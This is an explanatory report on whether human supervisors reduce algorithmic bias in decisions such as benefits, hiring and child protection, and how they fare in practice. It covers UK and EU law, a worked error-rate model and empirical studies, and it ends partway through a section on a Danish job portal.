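# Human supervisors as a check on algorithmic bias, and how systems can use their limited time well

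## Algorithmic bias, human supervisors and what the law requires

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a decision-making algorithm treats groups of people, to the disadvantage of one of them. The algorithm may sort job applications, score borrowers or check welfare claims. By November 2025, British central government bodies had listed more than 100 algorithmic tools on an official register, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and for scoring risk in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The figure comes from *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

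Many organisations use human supervisors to catch an algorithm's unfair or mistaken decisions. A supervisor has the authority to check and change those decisions. A review is one supervisor's examination of one case, and an override is a supervisor's decision that differs from the algorithm's. Supervisors are slower and more expensive than software, so an organisation has to ask whether their corrections make outcomes fairer and which cases they should review.

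An imaginary benefits agency uses an algorithm to decide 100,000 applications a year. Some applicants have moved from abroad, so their earlier jobs do not appear in the national employment register. The algorithm treats the gap as missing evidence and refuses many of these applicants even though they meet every condition for the benefit. It approves applicants with the same income and rent whose national work history is complete. Nobody at the agency intended this difference, and it could not be detected from a single refusal letter.

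### Unequal errors and unequal selection

The agency's algorithm makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Bias can also mean a difference in how often each group gets the favourable outcome, and a system can have one kind of bias without the other. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives a hiring example of the second kind. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and an AI system picks three of the women and four of the men for interview, so the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40. The company that built the system has set its own fairness threshold, which requires every group's rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails.

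Those figures do not show whether the system made any mistakes. If three women and four men were suitable, and the system picked those seven, its error rate is zero for both groups even though the selection rates differ. If four women and four men were suitable, it wrongly rejected one woman, so its error rate is 10% among the ten women and 0% among the men. If it instead picks four of each, selection is equal, but two of the chosen women may be unsuitable while two suitable women are rejected. The error rate among women would then be 40%.

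The group gap is the difference in error rate between two groups, in percentage points. It suits human supervision better than a comparison of selection rates does, because a supervisor who opens a file can find and correct a wrong decision, but no single file shows a selection rate. Selection rates still matter because a large difference between them is often the first sign of trouble, though someone then has to judge what it means. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a supervisor who sees selection rates of 0.30 and 0.40 may still consider the process fair, and that EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. The builder's 80% threshold would not bind the supervisor.

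### Where the bias comes from

One source of bias is that algorithms of this kind learn from past cases, so they learn less about people who rarely appear in them. Suppose that one in five applicants with a certain pattern of income is ineligible. The agency could estimate that share to within about 0.8 percentage points, 95% of the time, from 10,000 past files, but only to within about 8 points from 100 files. Training also usually aims to minimize the total number of errors, so where a small group differs from the majority, the algorithm tends to fit the majority's pattern.

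Inputs can also stand in for group membership. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the legal scholar Johann Laux gives the example of crime prediction, where a system may raise or lower a person's risk level because of their neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods differ in ethnic make-up, the address still carries information about ethnicity after the ethnicity column is deleted. Similarly, in the benefits example, a gap in the employment register partly reveals who has migrated.

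The third source of bias, the training labels, is harder to see from inside the system. Labels are the recorded "right answers" that the algorithm learns to reproduce, and at a benefits agency they are usually the decisions of earlier officials. If those officials refused migrants too readily, the algorithm learns to do the same, and it scores well when the agency tests it against the same records. A supervisor can catch this bias only by judging the file afresh, and one who learned the job from the same officials may fail to do so.

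### From application to record

Software turns an application form and its attachments into inputs such as income, household size, address and work history. The algorithm uses these to compute a score, for instance an estimated 0.93 chance that the applicant is eligible. High scores lead to approval and low scores to refusal.

Before a decision takes effect, the system may defer the case, which means passing it to a supervisor instead of deciding it. A deferral rule determines which cases are passed on. The agency might defer every case with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, or all proposed refusals, or one case in twenty at random. The supervisor reads the file, usually with the score in view, and either confirms the algorithm's proposal or overrides it. The applicant then receives a decision, and the agency stores a record.

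Bias can enter after the algorithm produces a score as well as before. If only middling scores are deferred to a supervisor, the supervisor will never see the migrant whom the algorithm refused with a score of 0.05. The supervisor may also be prejudiced, or may just agree with whatever is on the screen. If the record holds only the final outcome, nobody can tell later whether the supervisor changed anything. A useful record holds the inputs, the score, the reason for deferral, the supervisor's decision and the times at which the file was open.

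### Four points at which a person can look

The most demanding arrangement is to review every decision before it takes effect. This gives each applicant a human judgment, at least on paper, but the time supervisors need rises in direct proportion to the number of applications. In a British government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of AI adopters reported checking automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the regulator's closer look at recruitment, described below, gives reason to doubt whether all of this checking is meaningful.

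Reviewing only selected cases takes less of supervisors' time, but whether they catch the algorithm's errors then depends on which cases are selected. The algorithm's decision stands in every case that the deferral rule does not send to a supervisor, so any error in those cases affects the applicant.

An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, when the person affected asks someone to review it. Applicants know things about their own lives that no register records, which makes appeals a good source of corrections. But applicants must suspect a mistake and have the time, language skills and confidence to pursue it, and these may be scarcest in the group that the algorithm treats worst. Appeals also rarely correct mistaken approvals, because hardly anyone contests a decision in their favour.

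A later audit examines many stored decisions together. It usually comes too late to help the first applicants affected, but it can detect gaps between groups that a reviewer cannot see in single files. Auditors need to know who belongs to which group, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, now allows organisations that use AI systems to process sensitive data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Its recitals mention tools that assess eligibility for public permits and licences. The new provision does not require these organisations to check for bias.

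### Data protection law: when a human decision counts as human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusal of a benefit. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation cannot avoid the article by having someone merely sign off on the system's decisions. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), regulators advise that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it.

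In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice took a broad view of what counts as an automated decision. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, a final decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on an earlier automated one, even if the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. The decisions of a loan officer who always follows the credit score would therefore count as automated.

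The UK inherited Article 22, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from general prohibition to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation may take significant decisions in this way if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matters for any disability benefit.

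The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on employers' use of automated recruitment tools, gives the clearest account of what "meaningful" requires. The regulator asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Most of the employers believed they met this standard, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, and the law treats them as solely automated.

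The test therefore applies to each candidate separately, and helping to design the tool does not count towards it. Under a deferral rule at the benefits agency, applicants whose files a supervisor properly considers fall outside the rules on automated decisions, and everyone else is entitled to the safeguards. The Secretary of State can refine the definition by regulation. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), sets out the regulator's interpretation and went out for consultation in March.

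### The AI Act: who must keep the supervisor alert

The EU's AI Act treats supervision as a matter of product safety. It places duties on the provider, which develops the system, and on the deployer, which uses it (here, the benefits agency). The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk.

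Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

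None of this binds the agency yet. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers most stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI within regulated products. A system for public authorities that is already in use by the December 2027 date has until 2 August 2030 to comply, provided its design does not change significantly. The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

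Laux and Ruschemeier see a deeper problem in how the Act divides responsibility. The explicit duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, yet the bias occurs among the officials who use the system at the deployer. Psychological research links it to tiredness, training, workload, task difficulty and accountability for the result, as well as to screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions but has no say in how many files the agency gives each supervisor.

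Article 26(2) does address the agency, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers still have an implied duty to make supervisors aware of it, as far as they control its causes. They reason that the "necessary" training and support must be read together with Article 14. They call this reading plausible rather than certain. It fits the purpose of the Act, but no court can have tested it because the duties do not yet apply. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on both articles, which could settle the point.

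The duty would be hard to enforce even if it were clearly assigned. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, since careful supervisors also make mistakes. Re-running the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions that supervisors received and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. A string of refusals each confirmed after four seconds would suggest inattention. But the experts would often have no agreed right answer to compare the decisions with, particularly in disputes about fairness. It is also unclear how a court would divide responsibility for the breach between provider and deployer if a confusing screen and an excessive workload together caused supervision to fail.

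Providers may treat their duty as no more than putting a notice in the manual. On the Oxford podcast, Laux describes an organisation that hands its supervisor two sheets of paper about bias and ticks a box. To know whether the instructions worked, it would have to test the supervisor afterwards, which is slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier want the coming standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to apply to deployers as well as providers. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and they also warn that a supervisor trained to distrust the machine may start to overturn correct decisions, harming the applicants concerned.

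Better allocation of responsibility would still leave the agency short of time. Article 14 of the AI Act sets an amount of human work only for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. For benefit claims, neither the AI Act nor the UK rules set a minimum time per file or a maximum caseload. The agency must find people who are competent, trained and attentive enough to disagree with a machine that is usually right, and it has 100,000 applications a year for them to review.

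## How a supervisor's corrections change the error rates of different groups

A supervisor who reviews an algorithm's decisions about applicants can correct wrong decisions but can also overturn correct ones, so two rates describe the supervisor's work. The detection rate, d, is the share of reviewed wrong decisions that the supervisor corrects. The harmful override rate, h, is the share of reviewed correct decisions that the supervisor overturns.

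In the benefits example, 20,000 applicants a year have worked abroad (group B) and the other 80,000 have not (group A). The algorithm gets 4% of group A's decisions wrong and 10% of group B's, a group gap of 6 percentage points. That is 3,200 errors a year in group A and 2,000 in group B.

### The error rate after review

Let e be a group's error rate before review. Supervisors may see only some of the cases, so let r1 be the share of wrong decisions that they review and r0 the share of correct ones. They correct a fraction r1·d of the wrong decisions, which leaves e(1 − r1·d). Correct decisions make up 1 − e of the total, and supervisors spoil a fraction r0·h of them. The error rate after review, e′, is the sum of the two:

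e′ = e(1 − r1·d) + (1 − e)·r0·h

If supervisors review everything, r1 and r0 both equal 1, and the group gains only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·h, which means e must exceed h/(d + h). It is therefore harder for a supervisor to improve on a more accurate algorithm.

Suppose the agency's supervisors correct 60% of the wrong decisions they review (d = 0.6) and spoil 2% of the correct ones (h = 0.02). Review then breaks even at an error rate of 3.2%, just below group A's 4%. In group A, supervisors correct 1,920 wrong decisions and spoil 1,536 correct ones, so 80,000 reviews remove a net 384 errors. In group B, they correct 1,200 and spoil 360, so 20,000 reviews remove a net 840. The error rate falls to 3.52% in group A and 5.8% in group B, which narrows the gap from 6 points to 2.28. When d and h are the same for both groups, reviewing every decision always multiplies the gap by 1 − d − h,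 here 0.38.

EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The agency's supervisors meet that standard, though only narrowly in group A.

Supervisors may not treat the groups alike, however. A supervisor who cannot read foreign payslips, or distrusts them, will miss more wrongful refusals in group B and overturn more of its correct approvals. If d = 0.4 and h = 0.05 for group B alone, supervisors correct 800 of its errors and create 900 new ones. The agency's total number of wrong decisions still falls, so a manager who watched only the total would think review was working.

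| Full review of all 100,000 cases | Group A errors | Group B errors | Gap (points) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, no review | 4% | 10% | 6 | 5,200 |
| d = 0.6, h = 0.02 for both groups | 3.52% | 5.8% | 2.28 | 3,976 |
| Same, but d = 0.4, h = 0.05 for group B | 3.52% | 10.5% | 6.98 | 4,916 |
| d = 0.8, h = 0.06 for both groups | 6.56% | 7.4% | 0.84 | 6,728 |

The last row shows what could happen if the agency trained its supervisors to be more suspicious. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which an observer who flags more cases catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms. These supervisors catch 80% of errors but wrongly change 6% of correct decisions. The gap nearly closes, but about half of that change comes from the rise in group A's error rate.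 A smaller gap is therefore a poor measure of success unless the error rates are reported with it.

The number of overrides is a poor measure too. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7%. Their accuracy is 100% if they override all the incorrect recommendations, but 33.3% if they override the same number of correct ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes from three user studies that researchers should measure responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

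Reviewing fewer cases can also leave fewer errors. Suppose a deferral rule sends supervisors half of the wrong decisions in each group and a tenth of the correct ones, and d and h are again 0.6 and 0.02. Supervisors then review 12,080 cases, and about 3,830 wrong decisions remain, compared with 3,976 after reviewing all 100,000. The total is lower because they see far fewer correct decisions that they could wrongly change. But the gap between the groups is 4.19 points, because half of group B's many errors are never reviewed.

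### Better on average, worse for some

The average error rate can improve while some people lose, and not only with these numbers. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assume that, for each type, a person using the algorithm has an error rate somewhere between the person's own and the algorithm's. They show that, under this assumption, the pair can have a lower average error rate than either alone only if at least one type of case has a higher error rate than when the person decides unaided, and at least one has a higher error rate than when the algorithm decides alone.

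For each type of case, the error rate of the person and algorithm together (the pair) lies between the person's and the algorithm's. If the pair did better than the algorithm on every type, the person would have to be better than the algorithm on every type too, and the pair could never beat the person. So when the pair does beat the person, at least one type of case does no better than with the algorithm alone. A protected group such as migrants usually contains many types of case, so the types that lose out need not make up a whole group. They could be self-employed applicants, for example, whether migrants or not.

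Gaps between groups can also grow. In one of Donahue and colleagues' constructed examples with three equally common types, the average loss (a general measure of error) is 0.44 for the algorithm, 0.68 for the person and 0.40 for the two together. But the difference in loss between the best-served and worst-served types rises slightly, from 0.83 for the algorithm alone to just over 0.84 for the pair. They also show that the pair's gap cannot exceed the larger of the two separate gaps if the person is at least as good as the algorithm on one of those two types and the algorithm is at least as good as the person on the other. The agency could check whether this condition holds by having supervisors decide a sample of cases without the algorithm.

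### Errors in one file and bias across many

So far d has been a single number, but it depends heavily on why a decision is wrong. A clerk may have mistyped an applicant's income, the register may still list a partner who moved out last year, or the applicant may have attached proof of work abroad that the software could not read. In each case the file contains evidence against the decision, and a careful supervisor can find it.

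Bias learned from past officials' decisions leaves no such evidence. If those officials expected a longer work history from migrants but never wrote that down, each refusal looks like ordinary caution. A supervisor who reviews files one at a time does not make the comparison needed to see the pattern, which is between hundreds of refusals and the approvals of similar applicants from group A.

The best-known real example is an algorithm widely used in American health care to choose patients who need extra help, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and unequal access to care kept costs down for Black patients. A doctor who checked one patient's score against that patient's bills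 could therefore have found nothing wrong. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

People can struggle to detect discrimination even when they have the figures. For *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, psychologists showed people the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an invented company. Participants easily noticed underpayment when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department, but found it harder to detect otherwise.

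In the British benefits system, statisticians can see group disparities that the employees handling individual cases cannot. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out risky requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee who handles a referred request sees no risk rating and does not know that the model referred it. This guards against automation bias but also keeps the employee from seeing whom the model tends to select. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports on a later assessment, which acknowledged that the model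 was more likely to refer non-UK nationals. A difference in referral rates does not by itself show a difference in error rates.

If half of group B's errors come from a bias that supervisors cannot see, a detection rate of 0.6 on the visible half is only 0.3 across all of the group's errors. Full review then lowers group B's error rate to 8.8% instead of 5.8%. The agency may not notice this, because its estimates of e, d and h depend on what it counts as the right answer. If it treats past officials' decisions as correct, it will count a supervisor's approval of an eligible migrant as a harmful override.

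Once an audit has found such a bias, its findings can help supervisors review individual files. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (2022), which uses the Dutch tax agency's risk algorithm as its case study, distinguishes independent evidence that an output is wrong from information that the system is unreliable in a particular case. A payslip can provide independent evidence. If a note on the file read "the register does not cover work abroad", the supervisor would know that the system is unreliable in that case and would have a reason to doubt a refusal that otherwise looks sound.

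### Why hiding group membership can backfire

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that deleting migrant status from an algorithm's inputs may not prevent bias when the algorithm advises a person who still knows the applicant's group. By contrast, if the algorithm decided alone, and no other input revealed migrant status, two people who differed only in that status would receive the same decision.

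Suppose supervisors estimate how many months of qualifying work an applicant has. They believe migrants average 10 months less than non-migrants with otherwise identical files, but the true difference is 2 months. One version of the algorithm reports a single average for everyone with that kind of file, and another reports separate averages for migrants and non-migrants. If the agency used these figures directly, its estimates for the two groups would be the same under the first version and differ by 2 months under the second.

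With a supervisor in charge, the order reverses. The single average can show supervisors that their estimates are too high or too low in general, so they move both groups' estimates by the same amount. It contains nothing about the difference between the groups, and the 10 months remain. Separate averages contradict the mistaken belief. In the simplest version of the model, with equally large groups, a rational supervisor then arrives at an expected difference of

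(σ²·δ + ½n·τ²·Δ) / (σ² + ½n·τ²)

where δ is the believed difference, Δ the true one, n the number of past cases, σ² the random variation between individuals and τ² the supervisor's uncertainty about each group's average. This is a weighted average of belief and truth, and the truth gains weight as n grows. If the past cases weigh three times as much as the prior belief, the result is (10 + 3 × 2)/4, or 4 months.

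Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version for large samples, provided the supervisor has not ruled out the truth in advance. In that setting, the separate averages also make the supervisor's estimates more accurate, so the usual trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment disappears.

The result concerns only differences in treatment between otherwise identical people, not the gap in error rates between groups. It also assumes that supervisors are mistaken rather than hostile, and that the past data are sound. If the agency's records contain earlier officials' prejudice, showing supervisors separate averages would present that prejudice as fact.

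To test the idea, Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 online participants to predict how well people had done on a short maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of a comparison group. For some participants, this group included both men and women, while for others it included only people of the test-taker's gender. Participants made 14,248 predictions in total.

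Women had scored higher than men on average. But with profiles weighted to match the real population of test-takers, participants who saw mixed averages rated women lower than men. Among those who saw separate averages, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero. Hiding gender left a mistaken ranking in place, much as the model predicts.

The unweighted results complicate this account. When the men and women in the sample had similar ages and education, participants given mixed averages rated the sexes about equally. Separate averages then raised women's ratings relative to men's, which brought the ratings closer to the true scores but made them less equal. Participants seem to have misjudged how age and education relate to scores for each sex, rather than marking women down directly. The 2023 version of the paper labels these results preliminary. In the abstract of a later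 talk, *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis (2025) says the experiment confirms that excluding protected characteristics can have unintended consequences. However, the participants were paid volunteers guessing test scores, which is quite different from officials deciding on benefits.

### Fair advice, unfair decisions

Even when an algorithm has equal error rates across groups, a supervisor's corrections can make the final error rates unequal. Imagine a tool that flags 90% of ineligible applicants and 10% of eligible ones in both groups. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B are ineligible, then 69% of flagged applicants in group A and 86% in group B really are ineligible. A supervisor who wants to be right as often as possible therefore has a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the group. Morgan and Pass (2017) prove in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided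 Decision Making* that this problem is almost unavoidable. With two possible outcomes, it disappears only if the groups have nearly equal rates of ineligibility or the inputs separate eligible from ineligible people perfectly.

Rules that require a human decision often ignore how that person's corrections change the error rates of different groups. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, but its bias tests cover only the algorithm's output, according to an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute.

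Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for advice that won't make decisions less fair, however selectively people follow it. Suppose officials deciding alone approve 70% of eligible applicants in group A and 50% in group B, and an algorithm recommends approving 80% in both groups. If officials follow it only for group A, the gap in approval rates grows from 20 points to 30.

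Ge and colleagues prove that advice is safe from this if and only if it meets two conditions. Its gap must be no larger than the officials' existing gap. For every type of applicant, it must also be at least as generous as the officials to the disadvantaged group and no more generous than they are to the advantaged group. Recommending 70% for group A and 65% for group B would qualify, although that advice is itself unequal. Recommending 60% for both would also qualify, but it would harm eligible people in group A.

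Ge and colleagues simulated the approach with sentencing records from Virginia, where judges began to receive risk scores in 2002. For 54% of the 170 judges, an algorithm built only for accuracy made outcomes less fair than the judges' estimated decisions without advice. A conventionally fair algorithm did so for 14%, and the safe design did so for two judges, by a negligible amount. The simulation assumes that judges would follow each new tool in the same pattern as the old one. The mathematical guarantee doesn't need that assumption, but it does require knowing how people decide without advice, which the researchers estimated from cases before the tool was introduced. An agency that automated its decisions years ago may have no recent cases decided without advice.

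## What happened when people reviewed biased algorithms

In an experiment, researchers can make the comparison that such an agency lacks by having some people decide with an algorithm's advice and others without it. Field studies are less controlled, but they show what experienced staff do when the consequences are real. Most of the studies below measure selection rates rather than error rates, so a smaller difference between groups does not always mean that fewer people were wrongly selected or rejected.

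### Hiring and lending experiments

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's research service. The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they could measure. In February 2023, they had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. The same people played a trust game, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. Each received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and then decided how much to send back.

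The researchers trained AI models on these results, two for hiring and two for lending. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory models, which the researchers called "generic", also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a discriminatory one. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. The researchers told them what the AI took into account, and warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

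Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely, choosing the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI's overall grades for the two applicants were two points apart. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI in every case.

This weak influence was still enough to change which group did better. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians when the applicants were otherwise alike. Those given the fair AI showed no preference for women but still favoured Germans. Those given the discriminatory AI favoured men over women and Germans over Italians.

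Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate at which they followed the AI. But they did not resist the discriminatory AI more than the fair one, as they would have if they had been checking the advice for bias.

Before making any choices, 51% of participants said they preferred male applicants and 60% said they preferred Germans, with Germans tending to favour Germans and Italians to favour Italians. These stated preferences affected choices equally in all three conditions. The fair AI therefore neither helped people discriminate more precisely, as some researchers had feared, nor suppressed their preferences. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.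 They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

People also followed biased recommendations in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes how people screened candidates with help from an AI that favoured particular racial groups. According to a summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates when working without AI, but chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when given the biased recommendations. The 90% is the highest rate, not the average, and can't be compared with the 55% in the Commission's experiment because the tasks and measures differ.

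Wilson and colleagues also found that the AI could sway people who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant, so an organisation cannot find out whether its supervisors judge independently of a system by asking how much they trust it.

### Child-protection workers

Workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at resisting a faulty algorithm. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as the family's past contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. If a report scores 18 or more for the risk that a child will enter foster care, the tool flags it for mandatory investigation, and workers need a manager's approval to close the case without investigating.

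For more than a year, the tool sometimes showed the wrong score because of a technical fault, mainly database queries that returned zeros by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test for two forms of automation bias. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on a false alarm despite evidence against it.

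The workers avoided many errors of omission. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those scored too low and about 30% of the rest. After a visit, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

They were less successful at avoiding errors of commission. Workers investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had flagged as mandatory by mistake, overriding the other 43%. They investigated 66% of all reports flagged as mandatory, so they overrode fewer than 34% of the correct flags. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer study with almost the same title, describe a slight tendency towards automation bias in these flagged cases.

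The workers could open the same county records themselves, so they often had the correct information. That makes the fault more like a mistyped income on a benefit application than a bias learned from past decisions.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) looked at racial differences directly, comparing workers' decisions with those of a hypothetical automated policy that would investigate every report scoring 15 or more. The table shows the corrected figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which recalculated all the results after the county supplied better data.

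| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been, but about as unequal as their own earlier decisions. They mainly kept the tool from increasing inequality. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that racial and socioeconomic differences barely changed after the tool was introduced.

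Workers could have reduced the difference without recognising the tool's bias. If they had investigated 63% of the children whom the tool alone would have selected and 23% of the rest, regardless of race, the results would match the last row of the table almost exactly. Following a score only loosely weakens its effect on both groups, which reduces the difference between them. Choosing children at random would remove the difference altogether, but the decisions would be much less accurate.

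The error rates are therefore more informative. Stapleton and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. A decision not to investigate was accurate if neither happened. On this measure, the gap in accuracy between Black and white children was 13.6 percentage points for the tool alone and 5.8 for workers using it. Overall accuracy was 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, so the smaller gap did not come with more mistakes.

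However, these accuracy figures reversed when the analysis was corrected. The original analysis had the tool ahead by 4.5 points, and the corrected one had the workers ahead by 2. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. An investigation also changes what happens to a child afterwards, so nobody knows how the tool's choices would have turned out in cases where the workers chose differently.

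Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff to learn why they disagreed with the tool. Workers weighed the whole report, including what the caller had said, and allowed for the tool's limitations. In an example from GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a worker checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. Staff who discount old records may narrow a racial difference without intending to.

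A randomised trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence about cause and effect, though on a slightly different question. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a similar tool in a county where teams of about five workers discuss each new report. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could look up risk scores only for randomly chosen households. The trial covered 4,681 children.

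Access to the scores did not change the number of investigations, but it appears to have directed them towards children in greater danger. Children whose teams had access went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result that narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a result that narrowly met the threshold.

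Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50 to 80%, but these estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a problem with a statistical software command. They also found that, without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

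The trial tested what an algorithm adds to human decisions, but an organisation that appoints supervisors wants to know whether they improve on the algorithm alone. The county could not legally let the tool decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had, using statistical modelling rather than random assignment. They conclude that workers using the tool probably protected children better than the tool would have alone, and that the workers limited the excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income families.

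### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity and a lower ratio means women are under-represented.

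If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. The candidates recruiters picked from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791. Recruiters then searched for more candidates themselves, which raised the ratio for everyone they contacted to 0.854. When they searched without using the list, the ratio was 0.813.

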